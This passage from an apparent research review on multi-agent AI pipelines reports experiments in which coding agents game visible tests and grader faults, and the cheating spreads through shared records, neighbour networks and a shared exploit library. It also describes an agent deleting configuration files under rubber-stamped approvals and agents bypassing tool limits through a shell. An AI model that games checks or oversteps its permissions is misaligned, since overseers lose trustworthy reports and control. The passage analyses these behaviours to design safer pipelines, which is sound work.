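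When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

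The cheats in those teams arose on their own, so the teams that saw one may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. A later experiment dealt with this by planting the cheats:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

This is strong evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes more cheating, at least on problems where an honest solution can't pass. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

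Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the agents moved to a second problem, none of them cheated.

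Vaid's experiments didn't test fixed roles, since nearly all the agents had the same job. The closest experiment added an agent whose only role was to review submissions. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. A separate reviewer therefore isn't enough if rejected work stays where others can read it. A pipeline could pass on only approved work, but Vaid didn't test that.

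A short action list didn't prevent the cheating either. The agents had five tools, for listing, reading and writing files, running the tests and submitting the result. They cheated by writing and submitting code, which the task required them to do. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

Handing work over to a new agent reduced the cheating. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. Pipelines that start each step with a new agent may get some of the same benefit.

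Cheating can also spread when researchers don't plant it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. They had solved 37 properly when one agent found a fault in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, a method for exploiting the fault spread through a shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

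### Noticing and repairing mistakes

One argument for free agents is that the same freedom lets them notice mistakes and act on them. An engineer agent in a MetaGPT-style pipeline cannot send back a faulty requirement. In Vaid's experiments, agents could refuse the task and explain why, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so every time it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents could also warn one another. In one experiment without labels on the submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate cheat. That fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 when there were two warnings. But 82% of agents still cheated if the warning came after the cheat had been accepted into the record.

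According to tbreak, about 24% of the agents in the DeepMind study checked suspicious proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools for stopping the cheat. These agents arguably had too little power. Letting them suspend the grader until a person had looked at it would have been useful and fairly safe.

The game-building study offers evidence about repair in longer projects. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on tests of their games' code, at 59.4 and 59.8 out of 100. But players in blind comparisons much preferred GPT-6 Astra's games, which had an expected win rate of 69% against an average opponent, compared with 26% for Kimi K3's.

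Bai and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how the agents looked for faults. Nearly 90% of GPT-6 Astra's checks involved building and running the whole game, which makes camera and control problems visible. In contrast, 63.5% of Kimi K3's checks never displayed the game. A pipeline that ran only code tests could have let the same faults through. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and a designer could also write "run the game and fix what looks wrong" into a fixed workflow.

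Free agents don't always correct their mistakes. Most of the models that took over the drifting investment fund didn't consistently sell the wrong stocks, although they could have. Jha and colleagues' free agents also often kept a wrong diagnosis.

None of these studies measures both sides of the trade-off. A good experiment would plant the same mistakes in a project, give the same model either a short list of actions or a shell, and count how many mistakes the model repaired and how much unrelated damage it did.

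### Limits on tools or limits on roles?

The evidence favours restricting tools and permissions over assigning roles as a way to limit damage. A role prompt can make a bad choice less likely, as the statement of scope did for Claude Code, but only an enforced limit still works after the model has made that choice. Zhu and Cai add that copies of one model with different role names aren't independent checks on each other, because they may share the same errors. They consider separate agents easiest to justify when the agents differ in more than their role names, for example in their permissions or models.

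Roles can be a convenient way to organise permissions, but the protection comes from denying the agent a permission, and it would be just as strong if the agent had no role.

Restricted tools also make actions easier to check. When an agent asks to delete a file through a dedicated tool, the software can confirm which agent is asking and which file it is, and record the request. If the agent uses a shell instead, the software first has to work out what the command will do. Zhu and Cai warn that if an agent can fall back on a less structured interface when a tool rejects a request, the same rules must apply there, or the agent can bypass them. Several actions that are each permitted can also produce a combined result that nobody would have allowed.

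Asking a person to approve risky actions is another option, but people get used to clicking "yes". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports a complaint about an agent that repeatedly deleted configuration files while its user approved each request without reading it.

Limiting an agent's permissions usually reduces its flexibility less than restricting it to a short list of actions. In the file-cleaning example, the user could move the survey to a protected folder, let the agent change files only in the project folder and have the software keep deleted files for 30 days. The agent could then use its shell to remove the drafts as well as the temporary files, and the user could recover anything it shouldn't have deleted.
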